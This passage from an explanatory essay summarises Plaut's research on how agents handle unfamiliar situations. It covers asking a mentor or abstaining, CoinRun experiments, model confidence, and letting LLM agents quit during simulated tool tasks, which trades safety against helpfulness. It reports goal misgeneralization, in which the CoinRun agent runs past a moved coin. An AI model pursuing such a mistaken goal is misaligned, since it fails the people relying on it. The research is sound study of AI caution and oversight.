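Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley, proposes that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should ask a supervisor for help or fall back on a known safe action, such as doing nothing. He argues that more training can't remove the need for this, because some gaps in the data are ambiguous. His example is a coffee-making robot that has only ever worked on a clear table. If it finds a vase there, nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase would be bad.

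Plaut doesn't count a deployment failure as a failure to generalize if the problem was already present in the training environment but nobody observed it because it was rare. A failure on X would presumably fall under this exclusion, which fits the support definition. But the agents in his theorems decide when to be careful by measuring how far a situation is from familiar ones, so they would probably ask for help if they reached the later columns of the lock. Classifying failures by support while having agents act on distance seems reasonable, because an agent has no direct access to the source of its training data.

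The first experiments Plaut describes used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level, and compared rules for when it should do so.

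Several detectors designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. Two simple rules worked best. One was asking for help when the agent's most probable action had a low probability. The other was asking with a fixed probability at every step, which helps because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so has more chances to ask. Plaut points out that this would not work if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm.

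A coin in the middle of the level is outside both the support of the training source and the sample, so the two main definitions agree that it is out of distribution. The detectors still had trouble with it. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than such detectors usually face.

Plaut and his colleagues first tested language models on multiple-choice questions. Across 15 models, the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was correct. This was true even of chat models, whose probabilities were poor estimates of their accuracy.

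They then tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools, and told the models that they could quit. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Just mentioning the option raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

Helpfulness fell surprisingly little, but the experiment didn't test a prompt that asked for caution without letting the model quit. Plaut acknowledges that the improvement may come from the mention of safety rather than from quitting. The instructions also told models to stop when they couldn't rule out bad consequences, so the results are evidence about caution under risk more than about recognising unfamiliar inputs.

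Plaut's theoretical work is about what caution can guarantee when mistakes may be permanent. Suppose one of two unlabelled doors leads to lasting reward and the other to lasting failure. An agent can't learn which is which by trial and error, because a wrong choice can't be undone. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run while asking for help less and less often. They assume that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly.

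A later result by Liaw and Plaut does not require a mentor. At each step, the agent either acts or abstains, and abstaining always earns zero. Within a certain distance of a familiar situation, the agent acts unless it has enough evidence that acting there earns less than zero. Beyond that distance, it always abstains. The distance is larger for agents that will run longer. In the long run, the agent's average shortfall against the best possible policy approaches zero if situations are independent draws from one source and rewards change gradually with distance. The lock fits that last condition poorly if we measure distance in button presses, because a winning run that earns 30 can differ by a single press from one that earns nothing.
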